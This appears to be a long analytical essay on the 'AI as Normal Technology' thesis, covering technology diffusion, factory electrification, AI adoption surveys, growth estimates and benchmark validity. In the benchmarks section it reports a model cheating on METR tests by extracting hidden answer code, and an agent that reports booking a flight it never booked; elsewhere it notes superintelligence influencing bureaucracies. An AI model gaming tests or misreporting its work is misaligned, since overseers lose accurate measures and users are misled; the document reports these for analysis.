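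The default rule isn't that extreme, since specific evidence can override it. It also depends less on AI being like electricity than the critic suggests. Factories took decades to benefit from electricity largely because their owners had to reorganise buildings and jobs. The critic objects that slow adoption is a result of the institutions and not the technology, but Narayanan and Kapoor could agree. If hospitals themselves cause the delay, they should be slow to adopt any technology, however strange.

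But this defence applies only to effects that pass through slow institutions. In a 2026 interview with Narayanan, the political scientist Yascha Mounk raised the possibility of companies designed around AI from the start, which would have no old habits to change. An AI company using its own systems for research would also avoid much of the delay.

The best candidates for specific evidence are features that earlier technologies lacked. Clark, the Anthropic co-founder, compares AI that can develop its own successor to a 3D printer that could print itself a finer print head without any outside technology. He writes that no technology of that kind has existed before, and in May 2026 he thought it could arrive within two years. Thompson similarly notes that cars changed the world but did not turn themselves into fighter jets. This is the right sort of argument for an exception because it names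 a difference and explains why it would matter. But Clark's version was still a forecast when he made it, and the rule requires evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay doesn't specify how much evidence would be enough.

### The ladder of generality

AI might also be an exception because it is so general. Electricity became useful only after people invented lamps, motors and appliances, and software has also needed separate products for separate jobs. A machine that could do everything as soon as someone switched it on would skip the stage of developing such products.

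Narayanan and Kapoor answer with what they call the ladder of generality. Each rung is an advance in computing methods that rests on the ones below. Moving up a rung reduces the effort a programmer needs to get a computer to do a new task, so a programmer or user can get more tasks done with the same effort. For example, to translate French into English with ordinary programming, someone has to work out all the rules and write them down. With machine learning, someone collects examples of translated sentences and trains a model on them. With a large language model, asking for the translation is almost enough, and making a translation app has become fairly trivial.

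Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect the next step toward more general AI to be AGI, the point at which nobody would need to develop applications. The effort of developing them has fallen mainly where mistakes do little harm or a computer can simulate the task. The game-playing program AlphaZero taught itself chess in a few hours by playing against itself, with little more than a description of the game. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better technology let them drive in more realistic conditions, and this produced better data for improving the technology. But the loop took more than two decades, because safety limited how much each round could expand on the one before. Many other jobs depend on knowledge that organisations have never written down. An AI system may have to learn these jobs separately in each industry, or even in each company, and companies may not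 want to share their data.

The first AI researchers also thought they were near the top of the ladder, because once they had programmable machines, only the software seemed to be missing. Learning from few examples is now often called the last missing piece, and Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that this is the same mistake. Language models can already learn from a few examples in a prompt, but only for some tasks, and there may be no single breakthrough that extends this to all tasks.

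Software development is the hardest case for this argument. In April 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that general methods had never come close to replacing human expertise in making AI products. Their example was social media feeds, where a model recommends the posts but the surrounding product can need about a million lines of manually written code. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* says this is already false. It reports that some companies now write very little code by hand and that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has written about 90 percent of its own code. Narayanan himself told Mounk that AI now writes most code.

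So the example has aged badly, but I don't think the ladder falls with it.

Narayanan argued in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a keynote to machine learning researchers in Seoul that July, that a coding agent is itself an application, which people had to design around a language model. AI that writes code makes applications much easier to write, but it does not shorten the time needed to test a self-driving car on real roads.

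### How far the view reaches

Narayanan and Kapoor limit the scope of their claims. They leave out military AI because it involves classified capabilities and has its own dynamics. They describe a world with far more advanced AI than today's, in which much of people's work consists of controlling AI, but say they don't know what comes after that. They compare themselves to someone at the start of the Industrial Revolution, who could usefully have thought about an industrial world but could not have predicted electricity or computers.

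The most precise limit comes from *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement published in Asterisk in November 2025. It grew out of the July workshop on near-term disagreements. Nicholas Carlini brought the two groups together and wrote a first draft from conversations with them there and at other events. The others then rewrote it several times, until they were satisfied that it represented their views.

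Both sides agreed that AI would be a normal technology before strong AGI. They reasoned that when a machine takes over a task, the people who did it can usually move to another. Similarly, automating one part of AI research leaves another part as the bottleneck, so progress speeds up but not dramatically. Strong AGI would break this pattern because it would, by definition, also be better than people at moving to new tasks. Kokotajlo's side added in a note that AI might stop being normal somewhat earlier, especially if a long time passes between AI matching top humans at most jobs and matching them at nearly all.

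Narayanan and Kapoor accept that if someone develops and deploys strong AGI within a decade, their view "has failed and/or is no longer useful". If it arrives more gradually, they think the framework might remain helpful during the transition, although the endpoint would come later than the period they consider.

This makes the view partly testable, because it names a kind of system and a deadline of about 2035. The "and/or" makes the test less strict, since a framework can stop being useful without having been wrong. It may also be hard to tell whether the test has been met. The guide says people won't necessarily know whether someone has built AGI, even afterwards. That seems too pessimistic about strong AGI in wide use, because people would probably notice systems that did virtually everything better and more cheaply than top humans. The problem is more serious if a company keeps such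 a system to itself.

The limit in the 2026 keynote makes the view much harder to refute. Narayanan called the framework correct and useful "unless and until" a discontinuity makes AI's future effects look very different from past ones. Taken literally, this claim can hardly fail, because if AI's effects stopped resembling those of earlier technologies, that would itself be a discontinuity. To make the limit informative, he would have to say in advance which events count as one.

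His one example is recursive self-improvement, and his statements about it differ in emphasis. O'Reilly, a technology publisher, quotes him as saying that its arrival would not be an exception to the historical patterns. The guide explains that many limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it can't overcome them by improving its own design. But the guide also acknowledges that recursive self-improvement would make the thesis more likely to be wrong. These statements are consistent if he expects the patterns to survive recursive self-improvement but would be less sure of them if it happened. Recursive self-improvement would then not refute the view by itself, but it would show whether the outside limits hold.

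The two predictions about forecasting and persuasion don't settle much either. Narayanan and Kapoor offered them as ways to tell whether AI is behaving like normal technology, but according to the guide, the core of the thesis is its account of cause and effect, not any particular impact. An AI that beat every human forecaster would prove one prediction wrong without refuting the thesis.

A better test would be to watch what happens after AI agents become capable enough to transform an occupation. Narayanan and Kapoor planned to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project for evaluating agents, into an early warning system for such moments. They wrote that these moments would test their claims about barriers outside the technology much more severely. If an occupation then changed within a year or two, that would be evidence against those claims well before 2035. If it changed over decades,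 that would be better evidence for their view than slow change while the agents were still unreliable.

### Whether "normal" is the right word

Mounk agreed with Narayanan about the speed of change, recalling that in 2017 someone in Silicon Valley pointed at a green field and promised that robots would be building skyscrapers there in eighteen months. But he told Narayanan that something on the scale of electricity still feels "pretty abnormal". Narayanan's answer was mostly about policy. If AI transformed work within a year or two, governments would have no time to help people learn new skills and find new jobs, and could only prepare for mass unemployment. If the change takes decades, those ordinary measures can work, although he thinks governments need to respond faster than they did to social media. Used this way, "normal" describes the response to AI more than its effects. In the keynote,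 he said the word doesn't mean AI is like "a hammer or a toothbrush".

This is a reasonable use of "normal", but few people would guess it from the title. Narayanan summed up the future of work as "Everything will change yet mostly stay the same" on his *AI as Normal Technology* slides for a World Bank conference. A reader could find that either alarming or soothing.

Using one label for three claims also makes it easy to shift from one to another. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* accuses Narayanan and Kapoor of moving from the claim that AI's effects arrive gradually to the claim that AI is continuous with past technologies, and from there to the claim that it is normal. In the guide, they reply, in effect, that they never sorted technologies into normal and abnormal ones. They say only that people should treat AI like other powerful general-purpose technologies, which they call a very weak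 claim. This reply emphasises the prescription, but their original essay also used the label as a description and a prediction, which need their own evidence.

Mounk was less sure he agreed with Narayanan about the eventual scale of the change. The long-run automation of most cognitive tasks, which Narayanan and Kapoor think possible, sounds a lot like AGI. In the joint statement they say plenty would remain for people to do, such as controlling AI systems and deciding how to use them. Strong AGI could presumably do that work too. If automation goes that far, the difference between the two futures depends partly on whether people choose to keep these jobs, and it becomes hard to separate what Narayanan and Kapoor predict from what they recommend.

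Other critics think the word "normal" concedes too much to AI. Audrey Watters (2026), in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, a talk on AI in education, asks what changed after Narayanan and Kapoor's 2024 book, *AI Snake Oil*. She doesn't believe AI now works as advertised, and wonders whether people have grown used to the deception. To her, calling AI normal suggests that technology always leads to progress and that people have no choice but to go along.

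The change of subject has a simpler explanation. In *At a glance*, a list of their essays, Narayanan and Kapoor describe the earlier project as a criticism of dubious and harmful products already in use, and the later one as more forward-looking. They want society to shape how it uses AI, and their essay explicitly rejects the idea that technology determines its own future. Watters still disagrees with them, because the guide says that AI "is not going away" and won't become a niche that most people can ignore, and she wants society to remember that it can refuse AI.

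Readers who find both *AI 2027* and the normal technology essay too extreme often look for a middle position. The guide warns that this is surprisingly hard, because the two explain technology's effects on society differently, and mixing them can produce an "internally inconsistent hodgepodge". For example, someone who thinks organisations will limit AI's effects however capable it becomes can't also expect a laboratory breakthrough to transform the economy in a year. For the same reason, Narayanan and Kapoor say that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be completely wrong than slightly wrong.

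The warning is against mixing the explanations, and people can still be unsure which one is right. Someone who doesn't know whether strong AGI will arrive within a decade can consistently take both possibilities seriously.

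## How fast a new technology changes an economy

Economies have taken decades to make full use of even their best inventions, and this is the historical pattern Narayanan and Kapoor rely on most. If AI follows it, people will have time to retrain and governments to write rules.

### Four stages

In his 2026 keynote, published on AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan divided the path from invention to economic change into four stages. In his World Bank slides, he gives each stage its own measure and limits on its speed.

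| Stage | Example from software | How to measure it | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Large language models | Standard tests (benchmarks) | Researchers crowd around the same ideas |
| Products | An AI code editor | Studies of whether professionals do better with the product | Reliability lags behind capability |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps | Surveys of use | People need time to learn, and mistakes can be dangerous |
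| Adaptation | Software made to fit each user | Economic statistics | Organisations, laws and norms have to change |

The limit on how fast AI methods develop is the weakest. In their Knight Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study of more than a billion citations in 241 subjects, co-written by James Evans, who also co-wrote the paper on AI as a social technology. The study found that new ideas have a harder time breaking through in fields that publish more papers, as AI does. But Narayanan and Kapoor's argument doesn't depend on this limit, because they expect most of the delay to come after the methods are developed.

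Products take longer to develop when an AI system can only learn a job by doing it, as self-driving cars did over two decades. The AI Futures Project doubts that this is good evidence about future AI. A teenager learns to drive in a few months, sometimes after ten or twenty hours at the wheel, so the two decades may just reflect how inefficiently current AI learns from data, and the group sees no reason for that inefficiency to last. This is a good argument about learning to drive, but a weaker one about proving that a car is safe, because regulators don't have the long experience with a new kind of driver that examiners have with teenagers. Some knowledge also requires experiments on people, such as drug trials, and Narayanan and Kapoor think societies won't and shouldn't let AI developers scale those up quickly.

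Narayanan expects adaptation to be the slowest stage, and says it has hardly begun even in software, where people adopted AI early. He speculates that if coding agents could write huge programs without bugs, each team might have its own software, and companies that sell one program to millions of customers might no longer be needed. He admits that nobody knows what adaptation will look like. That is reasonable, but it makes adaptation hard to recognise, so his claim that it has barely started is hard to check.

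### The sepsis tool

Narayanan and Kapoor listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime or mistreat a child. Most used simple statistical formulas that were decades old. They think safety is a major reason, since a complicated model's behavior is hard to predict outside the conditions in which it was tested.

The main example in "AI as Normal Technology" is a tool from Epic, a hospital software company, that predicted which patients would develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed highly accurate in internal tests. But one of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which are used to treat sepsis, so on old records it could score well by relying on diagnoses doctors had already made. In hospital use, where it was supposed to warn doctors before they made the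 diagnosis, it missed two thirds of the cases and overwhelmed them with false alerts.

This is a good reason for hospitals to be slow, but it's poor evidence that they are, because they were already using the tool on their wards when it failed. Automated trading was also already in use in financial markets when it probably contributed to a sudden crash in 2010, and regulators tightened the rules afterwards. Safety concerns limit adoption most reliably where someone has to give permission in advance, as the US Food and Drug Administration does for medical devices.

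### Electricity in the factory

*The Dynamo and the Computer* (David, 1990) made electrification the standard example of a technology that is slow to raise productivity. The economist Robert Solow had remarked in 1987 that one could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Paul David, an economic historian, replied that the same had been true of the dynamo, the machine that generates electric current, for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in the early 1880s.

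In most factories of that time, a single steam engine or water wheel drove all the machines. It turned iron or steel shafts that hung from the ceiling along the length of each floor, and leather belts carried the motion to them. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) explains that machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, and that all the shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use. A breakdown could stop a room or the whole factory.

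The first owners to install electric motors mostly kept all of this and replaced only the engine. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor in the basement drove 1,200 looms. The mill could draw its power from a dam upriver, but the factory floor looked the same. Factories that used a lot of power often had no reason to make even this change, because large steam engines were still cheaper to run.

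Owners later divided their machines into groups, each with a short shaft and its own motor, and eventually gave every machine its own motor, an arrangement called unit drive. Unit drive got rid of the overhead shafts, so a factory could put its machines in the order of the work, which made the production line practical. Workers had more freedom in how they did their jobs, so owners also had to change how they hired and trained them.

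Electric motors supplied well under half a percent of the power that drove factory machinery at the end of the 1880s, about 5 percent in 1899 and 11 percent in 1904, as David reports in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (2000). Their share passed half only around 1920 and reached about 78 percent by 1929. According to figures Devine uses, output per hour in American manufacturing grew by 12 percent between 1909 and 1919, and by 72 percent over the next decade. David found that the faster growth was strongly associated with unit drive, in which each machine has its own motor.

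The delay had several causes. David, quoted in Faster, Please!'s *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, blames the cost of replacing factories that still worked. The BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?* suggests that owners may also have struggled to imagine a completely different factory. It adds that by the 1920s mains electricity had become cheaper and more reliable, while new limits on immigration had made American workers more expensive. Owners therefore had other reasons to reorganise at that time, so electricity wasn't the only cause of the surge.

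This history supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view of how long the delay lasts, but gives weaker support to their view that change is gradual. After four slow decades, productivity rose about six times as much in one decade as in the one before. If AI follows the same path, it could have little effect on the economy for a decade or two and then change it a great deal within the following decade.

### Why some countries are quicker

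The political scientist Jeffrey Ding has found that countries differ widely in how well they spread new technologies, and that this affects their growth and power. In *Tomorrow's Electricity*, a review of Ding's book on the rise of great powers, Wellisz (2024) summarizes his main conclusion that growth depends more on using a technology across the whole economy than on leading in the industry that makes it. In the 1980s, Japan was ahead in semiconductors and consumer electronics, and many people expected it to overtake the United States. In Ding's account, retold in the Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony*, the United States did better because it had far more software engineers and computer scientists spread through its workforce, and could put computers to use almost everywhere. In *The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power*, Ding (2024) applies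 the same reasoning to China and argues that assessments of its rise pay too much attention to its ability to invent.

Early evidence on AI fits this. In *Mind the Gap*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) found large differences in AI use between the United States and Europe, and among European countries. Differences in the kinds of workers and companies explain an important part of the gaps, but AI use also depends closely on how companies manage their staff and whether they encourage them to use it. The speed of diffusion is therefore partly a choice, which is consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's advice to governments. But it also makes a timeline of decades less certain, since a country unusually good at spreading AI could do so faster than the historical average.

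### How much people use AI

Narayanan and Kapoor warn against counting AI users without considering how much they use it. In August 2024, a survey found that 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, meaning AI that produces text, images or code. Most of them used it rarely, so it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. If it saved a quarter of that time, the total saving would be 0.125 to 0.875 percent of all working hours, and labour productivity would rise by about the same percentage.

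*The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2025) puts adoption at 54.6 percent of adults aged 18 to 64, ten percentage points higher than a year before. The same economists now ask people who used generative AI for their job in the past week how many extra hours they would have needed without it. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026) reports that the savings rose from 1.62 percent of all working hours in early 2025 to 2.16 percent in early 2026. The 2026 figure is more than twice the top of the 2024 range, though it depends on people's guesses about their own work. If the savings kept rising by about half a percentage point a year, they would reach 10 percent in about 2040, but the increase may not stay steady.

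AI use is also widespread but shallow. According to the St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), at least a fifth of the workers in more than 80 percent of occupations use AI. But the share using it reaches half in only 40 percent of occupations and less than 3 percent of job tasks.

Companies' answers about AI use depend heavily on the question. The US Census Bureau asked firms whether they had used AI "in producing goods and services" in the past two weeks. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* estimated from the answers in late 2025 that firms using AI employed 11 percent of workers, one percentage point less than shortly before. A manager might not count an accountant's use of a chatbot as producing goods or services, and surveys that ask employees directly find more use. Some of those surveys also found that growth had stalled, and in one, the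 share of Americans using generative AI at work fell from 46 percent in June 2025 to 37 percent in September. The pause may have been temporary. Bick and colleagues found that the share of working hours saved rose from 1.75 percent in the third quarter of 2025 to 2.16 percent in the first quarter of 2026, although workers could save more time without more firms adopting AI.

Few companies have noticed much effect from AI. @IT's *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (2026) describes a survey of executives at about 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, published by the National Bureau of Economic Research in February 2026. About 69 percent of the firms used AI, but 89 percent reported no effect on productivity over the past three years, and more than 90 percent reported no effect on employment. The average gain in productivity was 0.29 percent. Over the next three years, the executives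 expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent and cut employment by 0.7 percent. Small businesses report more benefit, but they have not changed much either. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) describes a survey of 2,473 owners who had been through a Goldman Sachs programme for entrepreneurs and may not be typical. Of those who used AI, 93 percent said it had helped their business, but only 18 percent had fully built it into their core operations, and 84 percent said it had not changed their workforce.

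Customer spending suggests a faster pace of change. OpenAI said in October 2025 that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, but most paid nothing, so revenue is a better guide to value than user numbers. Mint put the AI revenue of the big technology firms at about $50 billion a year, and cited a JPMorgan Chase estimate that they would need about $650 billion a year to justify their planned spending. Some companies were growing very quickly from a low base. When Anthropic announced a funding round in September 2025, it said its revenue had risen from a rate of about $1 billion a year at the start of 2025 to more than $5 billion a year by August. Such growth suggests that businesses are doing more than experimenting. But revenue measures what customers spend, not what they gain, and the two can differ for years, as they did with electric motors.

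Economists disagree about whether AI has already reduced employment among young people. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used payroll records to show that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development, while older workers in the same occupations did better. They put the fall at 13 percent relative to less exposed occupations.

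Interest rates also rose sharply in 2022, and technology companies cut back after hiring heavily during the pandemic. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors account for this by comparing workers within the same company, so that anything affecting the whole company cancels out. This works well for a general hiring freeze, but less well for one that falls mainly on junior programmers. Yale's Budget Lab reported in October 2025 that the mix of occupations was changing only a little faster than in earlier waves of technology, and that the change had begun before ChatGPT's release. Both this and Brynjolfsson's finding could be right, because young workers in a few occupations are too small a group to change the whole labour market much.

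### Using AI without asking

The AI Futures Project thinks that studying hospitals and courts is a habit left over from the 2010s. A hospital then needed meetings, a contract, IT experts and training sessions to use a predictive model, whereas a doctor can now consult a chatbot without asking anyone. The group cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Scott Alexander, a doctor and member of the group, says this matches what he sees among his colleagues. The group also cites a study in which lawyers' use of AI rose from 19 to 79 percent in a year. Employers may be unable to stop this. The St. Louis Fed's *Generative AI, Productivity and the Future of Work* mentions a news report that nearly half of American employees use AI tools that their employers have banned.

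The group concludes that the most aggressive users set the pace of adoption. It also rejects hours of use as a measure of importance, pointing out that the average person spends only a few minutes a week on Amazon. Another of its examples is from April 2025, when several news outlets suggested that the US government had used AI to work out its tariffs, because popular chatbots recommended the same odd calculation. The government denied it. Whether or not the story is true, a decision like that could take one chatbot session, which would hardly show up in a survey of working hours.

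Narayanan and Kapoor can accept most of this, because it describes early adoption, and they expect the long delay to come in adaptation. A doctor who checks a treatment plan with ChatGPT still works in the same hospital, with the same appointments and liability. The numbers for doctors and lawyers are also less striking given the finding that most workers use AI for few of their tasks. But the group's point about important decisions still holds. Individuals can do a lot of good or harm with AI long before anyone reorganises a hospital, so other things may change quickly even if the economy changes slowly.

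Narayanan uses what he calls the "decide, execute, deliver sandwich" to explain why individual use of AI doesn't quickly transform a whole job. He told Mounk that roughly a third of a software engineer's work is deciding what to build, a third is writing and fixing the code, and a third is checking the result, installing it and taking responsibility for it. If AI did all the coding instantly and nothing else changed, the job would still take two thirds of the time, and an engineer could finish at most one and a half times as much work. In practice, he says, the other two parts have expanded to fill the time saved, and the number of employed software engineers is still growing.

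Radiology is a harder case to explain. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. The profession is still forecast to grow for decades. Narayanan says in his slides that this doesn't seem to be because anyone has identified a skill at which radiologists beat AI, and he suggests that jobs may be more than bundles of tasks. That may well be so, but it doesn't fully explain the delay, and without a full explanation it's harder to know how long the delay will last.

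The AI Futures Project also makes the more radical argument that very capable AI could remove the obstacles itself. An AI company that built a superintelligence could use it to get past other bottlenecks, for example by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape.

This would make slow adoption elsewhere almost irrelevant, but only once superintelligence exists. The argument gives no reason to expect less capable AI to spread quickly. It also assumes that most red tape exists because nobody has been clever enough to remove it. A hospital may require a doctor's signature so that there is a person to hold responsible, and a more intelligent machine doesn't meet that need. Still, such rules last only as long as people want them, and if a hospital in another country dropped the signature and got better results, there would be a lot of pressure to change them.

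### What a few old technologies can show

A forecast based on steam, electricity and computers rests on a handful of cases, which historians picked because those technologies turned out to matter, so an average drawn from them isn't reliable. David's figures also show how uncertain the comparison is. Electric motors took 25 years to go from about 0.5 to 38 percent of factory power. Computers took only 18 years to make the same rise as a share of the services that businesses get from their equipment. The shorter time may not mean that diffusion is speeding up, because David thought the two measures weren't really comparable. On a better measure, he thought, computers were spreading at about the same rate as the earlier switch to unit drive, in which each machine had its own electric motor.

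Generative AI reached 40 percent of American adults within two years, while the personal computer reached 20 percent in three. But Narayanan and Kapoor note that a PC was expensive and that its owner may have used it for many more hours.

The causes of the delay are a more useful guide than its length, because each can be checked against AI. The cost of replacing a working factory mostly doesn't apply, because people use AI through computers they already own. The need to rearrange work does apply, and Narayanan emphasises this cause. AI might shorten that delay too, since a chatbot, unlike a dynamo, can help a manager plan a reorganisation. But the manager would still have to try the plan, find its flaws, and persuade the staff to go along. On balance, the analogy makes a long delay likely for AI roughly like today's, but it doesn't show that the delay would last 40 years.

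Disappointing statistics also settle little by themselves. David described three common explanations for the weak effect of computers, which were that the statistics missed the gains, that enthusiasts had oversold the technology, or that the gains were real but would take a long and costly transition. He favoured the third, but any of them could apply to AI. If an economist finds no effect in 2026, AI could be a technology that will disappoint, or its gains could be still to come, as those from electricity were for factories in 1900.

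### Two estimates of growth

Economists have also tried to calculate the effect of AI directly, and their estimates differ widely. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Daron Acemoglu estimates the gain in total factor productivity, which is output for a given amount of labour and capital together. He multiplies the share of the economy's tasks that AI takes over or assists by the average cost saving on those tasks. He estimates that AI could affect about 20 percent of tasks and that using it would be cost-effective for about 23 percent of those within ten years, or about 4.6 percent of all tasks. The evidence he uses suggests that AI saves about 27 percent of labour costs on such tasks, or about 14.4 percent of their total costs. Multiplying 4.6 percent by 14.4 percent gives a gain of about 0.66 percent over the whole decade.

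In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu ask whether AI could make the world economy grow about ten times as fast as it does now. At 3 percent a year, an economy doubles in 23 years, and at 30 percent it doubles in less than three. Their argument starts from a standard model in which output depends on capital, labour and ideas:

Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

Here *Y* is output, *A* is ideas, *K* is capital and *L* is labour, and α is often about one third. An economy can reinvest its output in more machines but not in more people, so it runs into diminishing returns. Doubling the machines alone raises output by only about 26 percent. If AI could do the work of people, the economy could buy more labour as well. Doubling both would double output, and new ideas from the extra AI researchers would raise it further. Growth would then keep speeding up until something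 else ran short.

The two estimates rest on different assumptions about how much human work AI can do. Acemoglu assumes AI will do less than 5 percent of tasks for a decade, while Erdil and Besiroglu consider AI that can replace human labour broadly. If people still had to do even a tenth of the work, and the rest was useless without it, output could grow at most tenfold, however fast the machines became. Erdil and Besiroglu call explosive growth plausible but think high confidence in it is unwarranted, partly because regulation and physical bottlenecks might prevent it.

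Acemoglu's estimate could prove too low without theirs being right. The time workers report saving with AI already implies a larger gain than his ten-year total. If labour accounts for a little over half of costs, as his figures imply, saving 2.16 percent of working hours produces a gain of about 1.2 percent, provided that people use the saved time equally well. Employers' reports suggest that they often don't. *High hopes* (Klement, 2026), an investor's commentary on the four-country survey, notes that the executives' average gain of about 0.3 percent over three years is close to what Acemoglu expects.

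## What test scores show about usefulness

Forecasts of AI's economic effects depend on how much human work AI can do, and people often judge that by its scores on standard tests, or benchmarks. In a benchmark, every AI system does the same tasks, and a computer usually marks the results. This makes benchmarks good for comparing models, but a high score may be weak evidence that a model could do someone's job.

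### The bar exam

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, reportedly scored in the top 10 percent of people taking the bar exam, which American law graduates must pass before they can practise. In their Knight Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this score is remarkably weak evidence of an ability to practise law. The exam mostly tests subject knowledge, and language models are very good at retrieving and applying memorised information. The exam gives less weight to practical skills, which are much harder to test in a standard format.

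Using test scores to judge usefulness raises a problem of construct validity, which means whether a test measures what people take it to measure. The same exam can be more valid for people than for machines. A person who has learned enough law to pass a legal exam has presumably picked up other skills too, but a language model may not have.

Narayanan and Kapoor think the easiest work to test is often the least representative. Sorting legal requests by area of law makes a good test question because it has clear right answers. Preparing a court filing is harder to test because good lawyers disagree about strategy, but automating it would change the profession far more. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026), which both men worked on, adds that any task specified precisely enough for a benchmark is also specified precisely enough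 for developers to train on.

Benchmarks can understate ability too. An agent may fail because a website asks it to prove that it is human, or because the testers can't afford to spend much on each of several hundred tasks.

Low scores therefore need as much care as high ones. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) introduced a benchmark of long professional tasks on which the best model scored only 12 percent. Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* reports that every model scored zero in law, in sharp contrast to their bar exam results. But it adds that safety filters lowered the overall scores of two of the top three models, so the results don't measure ability alone.

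### Many small chances to fail

Suppose a task has 100 steps, a system gets each step right 99 percent of the time, and any mistake ruins the result. The system will succeed about 37 percent of the time (0.99^100). Raising its accuracy to 99.9 percent per step would raise its success rate on the whole task to about 90 percent, but would raise its score on a test of single steps by only 0.9 percentage points.

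Both camps can use this calculation, because it explains why systems with excellent scores still fail at long jobs and why a small improvement could suddenly make them useful. It assumes that mistakes are independent and that the system never recovers from one. The second assumption is often wrong for a coding agent, which can run its program, see the fault and fix it, but it may hold for an agent that has sent a payment to the wrong account.

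Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tried to measure reliability separately from average success. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, running each task five times. One set of tasks simulated an airline's customer service, and the other required general research on the web and in files. Across 24 months of releases, reliability improved moderately on the airline tasks and barely on the general ones. Most models handled software tool failures well, but many did worse when the researchers reworded the instructions.

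Part of this result depends on how the researchers define consistency. If a model succeeds in a fraction *p* of its attempts at a task, its consistency score is (2*p* − 1)². The score is 1 if the model always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. If a model goes from always failing to succeeding in four attempts out of five, its score falls from 1 to 0.36, although most users would call that an improvement. The measure helps people who need to predict what an agent will do, but it can miss progress that matters to other users.

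Reliability also matters more when no one checks an agent's work. Rabanser and colleagues note that an agent that fails unpredictably on a tenth of its tasks may be a useful assistant but unacceptable when it works unsupervised.

### Time horizons

The best-known measure of progress on long tasks comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which an AI agent succeeds with a given probability. METR times people on more than a hundred software tasks and gives the model the same tasks. It then fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains. The 50 percent horizon is the human time at which the predicted chance of success is 50 percent. A ten-hour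 horizon doesn't mean that the AI works for ten hours, or that it can do half of everything a person does in that time.

The horizon is much shorter if the agent has to succeed more often. In February 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50 percent horizon of 14 hours 30 minutes (later lowered to about 12 hours) and an 80 percent horizon of 1 hour 3 minutes. The 80 percent horizon was less than a tenth of the 50 percent horizon. It would have been about a third if every minute of human work in a task carried the same chance of failure. The gap was probably larger because tasks of the same length differ a lot in difficulty, so the model could do some long tasks and still fail at some short ones.

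METR found in its first paper on the subject, in 2025, that the 50 percent horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Later estimates put the doubling time since 2024 at about four months, but the measurements have become harder to make. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the result depended heavily on how METR treated cheating. METR (2026) reports that the model exploited faults in the test, in one case extracting hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. Counting these attempts as successes would have made the score a poor measure of what the model could do without cheating.

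### Saturated tests and unreliable errands

In their joint statement in Asterisk in November 2025, the two camps predicted that most existing benchmarks would soon saturate, meaning that AI would match or beat human experts on every task in them. They thought AI might saturate every capability benchmark in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 by 2027 or 2028, perhaps with a single system that wasn't specially tuned for each test. They thought even the ARC-AGI puzzle tests might saturate.

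The best score on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, was about 5 percent in July 2025. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent, and Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, declared the tier saturated. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because Epoch corrected or removed faulty problems between them, but those changes can't explain most of the rise.

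Results on ARC-AGI-3, which tests how efficiently a system learns to handle unfamiliar puzzle environments, are less clear. When the benchmark appeared in March 2026, no model scored even 1 percent. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, Astra scored 99.9 percent with a special software layer and 62.7 percent with the benchmark's standard software. Only the higher score would count as saturation, and whether it meets the joint statement's condition about tuning is debatable. The benchmark's organisers say that even saturation wouldn't prove AGI, because closed, predictable puzzles leave out much of the real world's complexity.

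Experts have tended to underestimate progress on benchmarks. In 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute said recent results suggested that the median expert on its panel was substantially underestimating progress. This is a reason to doubt claims that the next tests, including GDPx, are out of reach for AI, but it isn't evidence that the tests have become more valid.

The joint statement also said that AI might still be unable to book a flight reliably at the end of 2029. It compared AI with a human travel agent, who might pick an inconvenient departure time but wouldn't book a flight to London instead of Paris. An AI system might get lost on the airline's website, book nothing, and then report that it had booked the flight. The *AI 2027* team thought such flaws would plausibly disappear within five years and probably within ten, while Narayanan and Kapoor thought it would take much longer.

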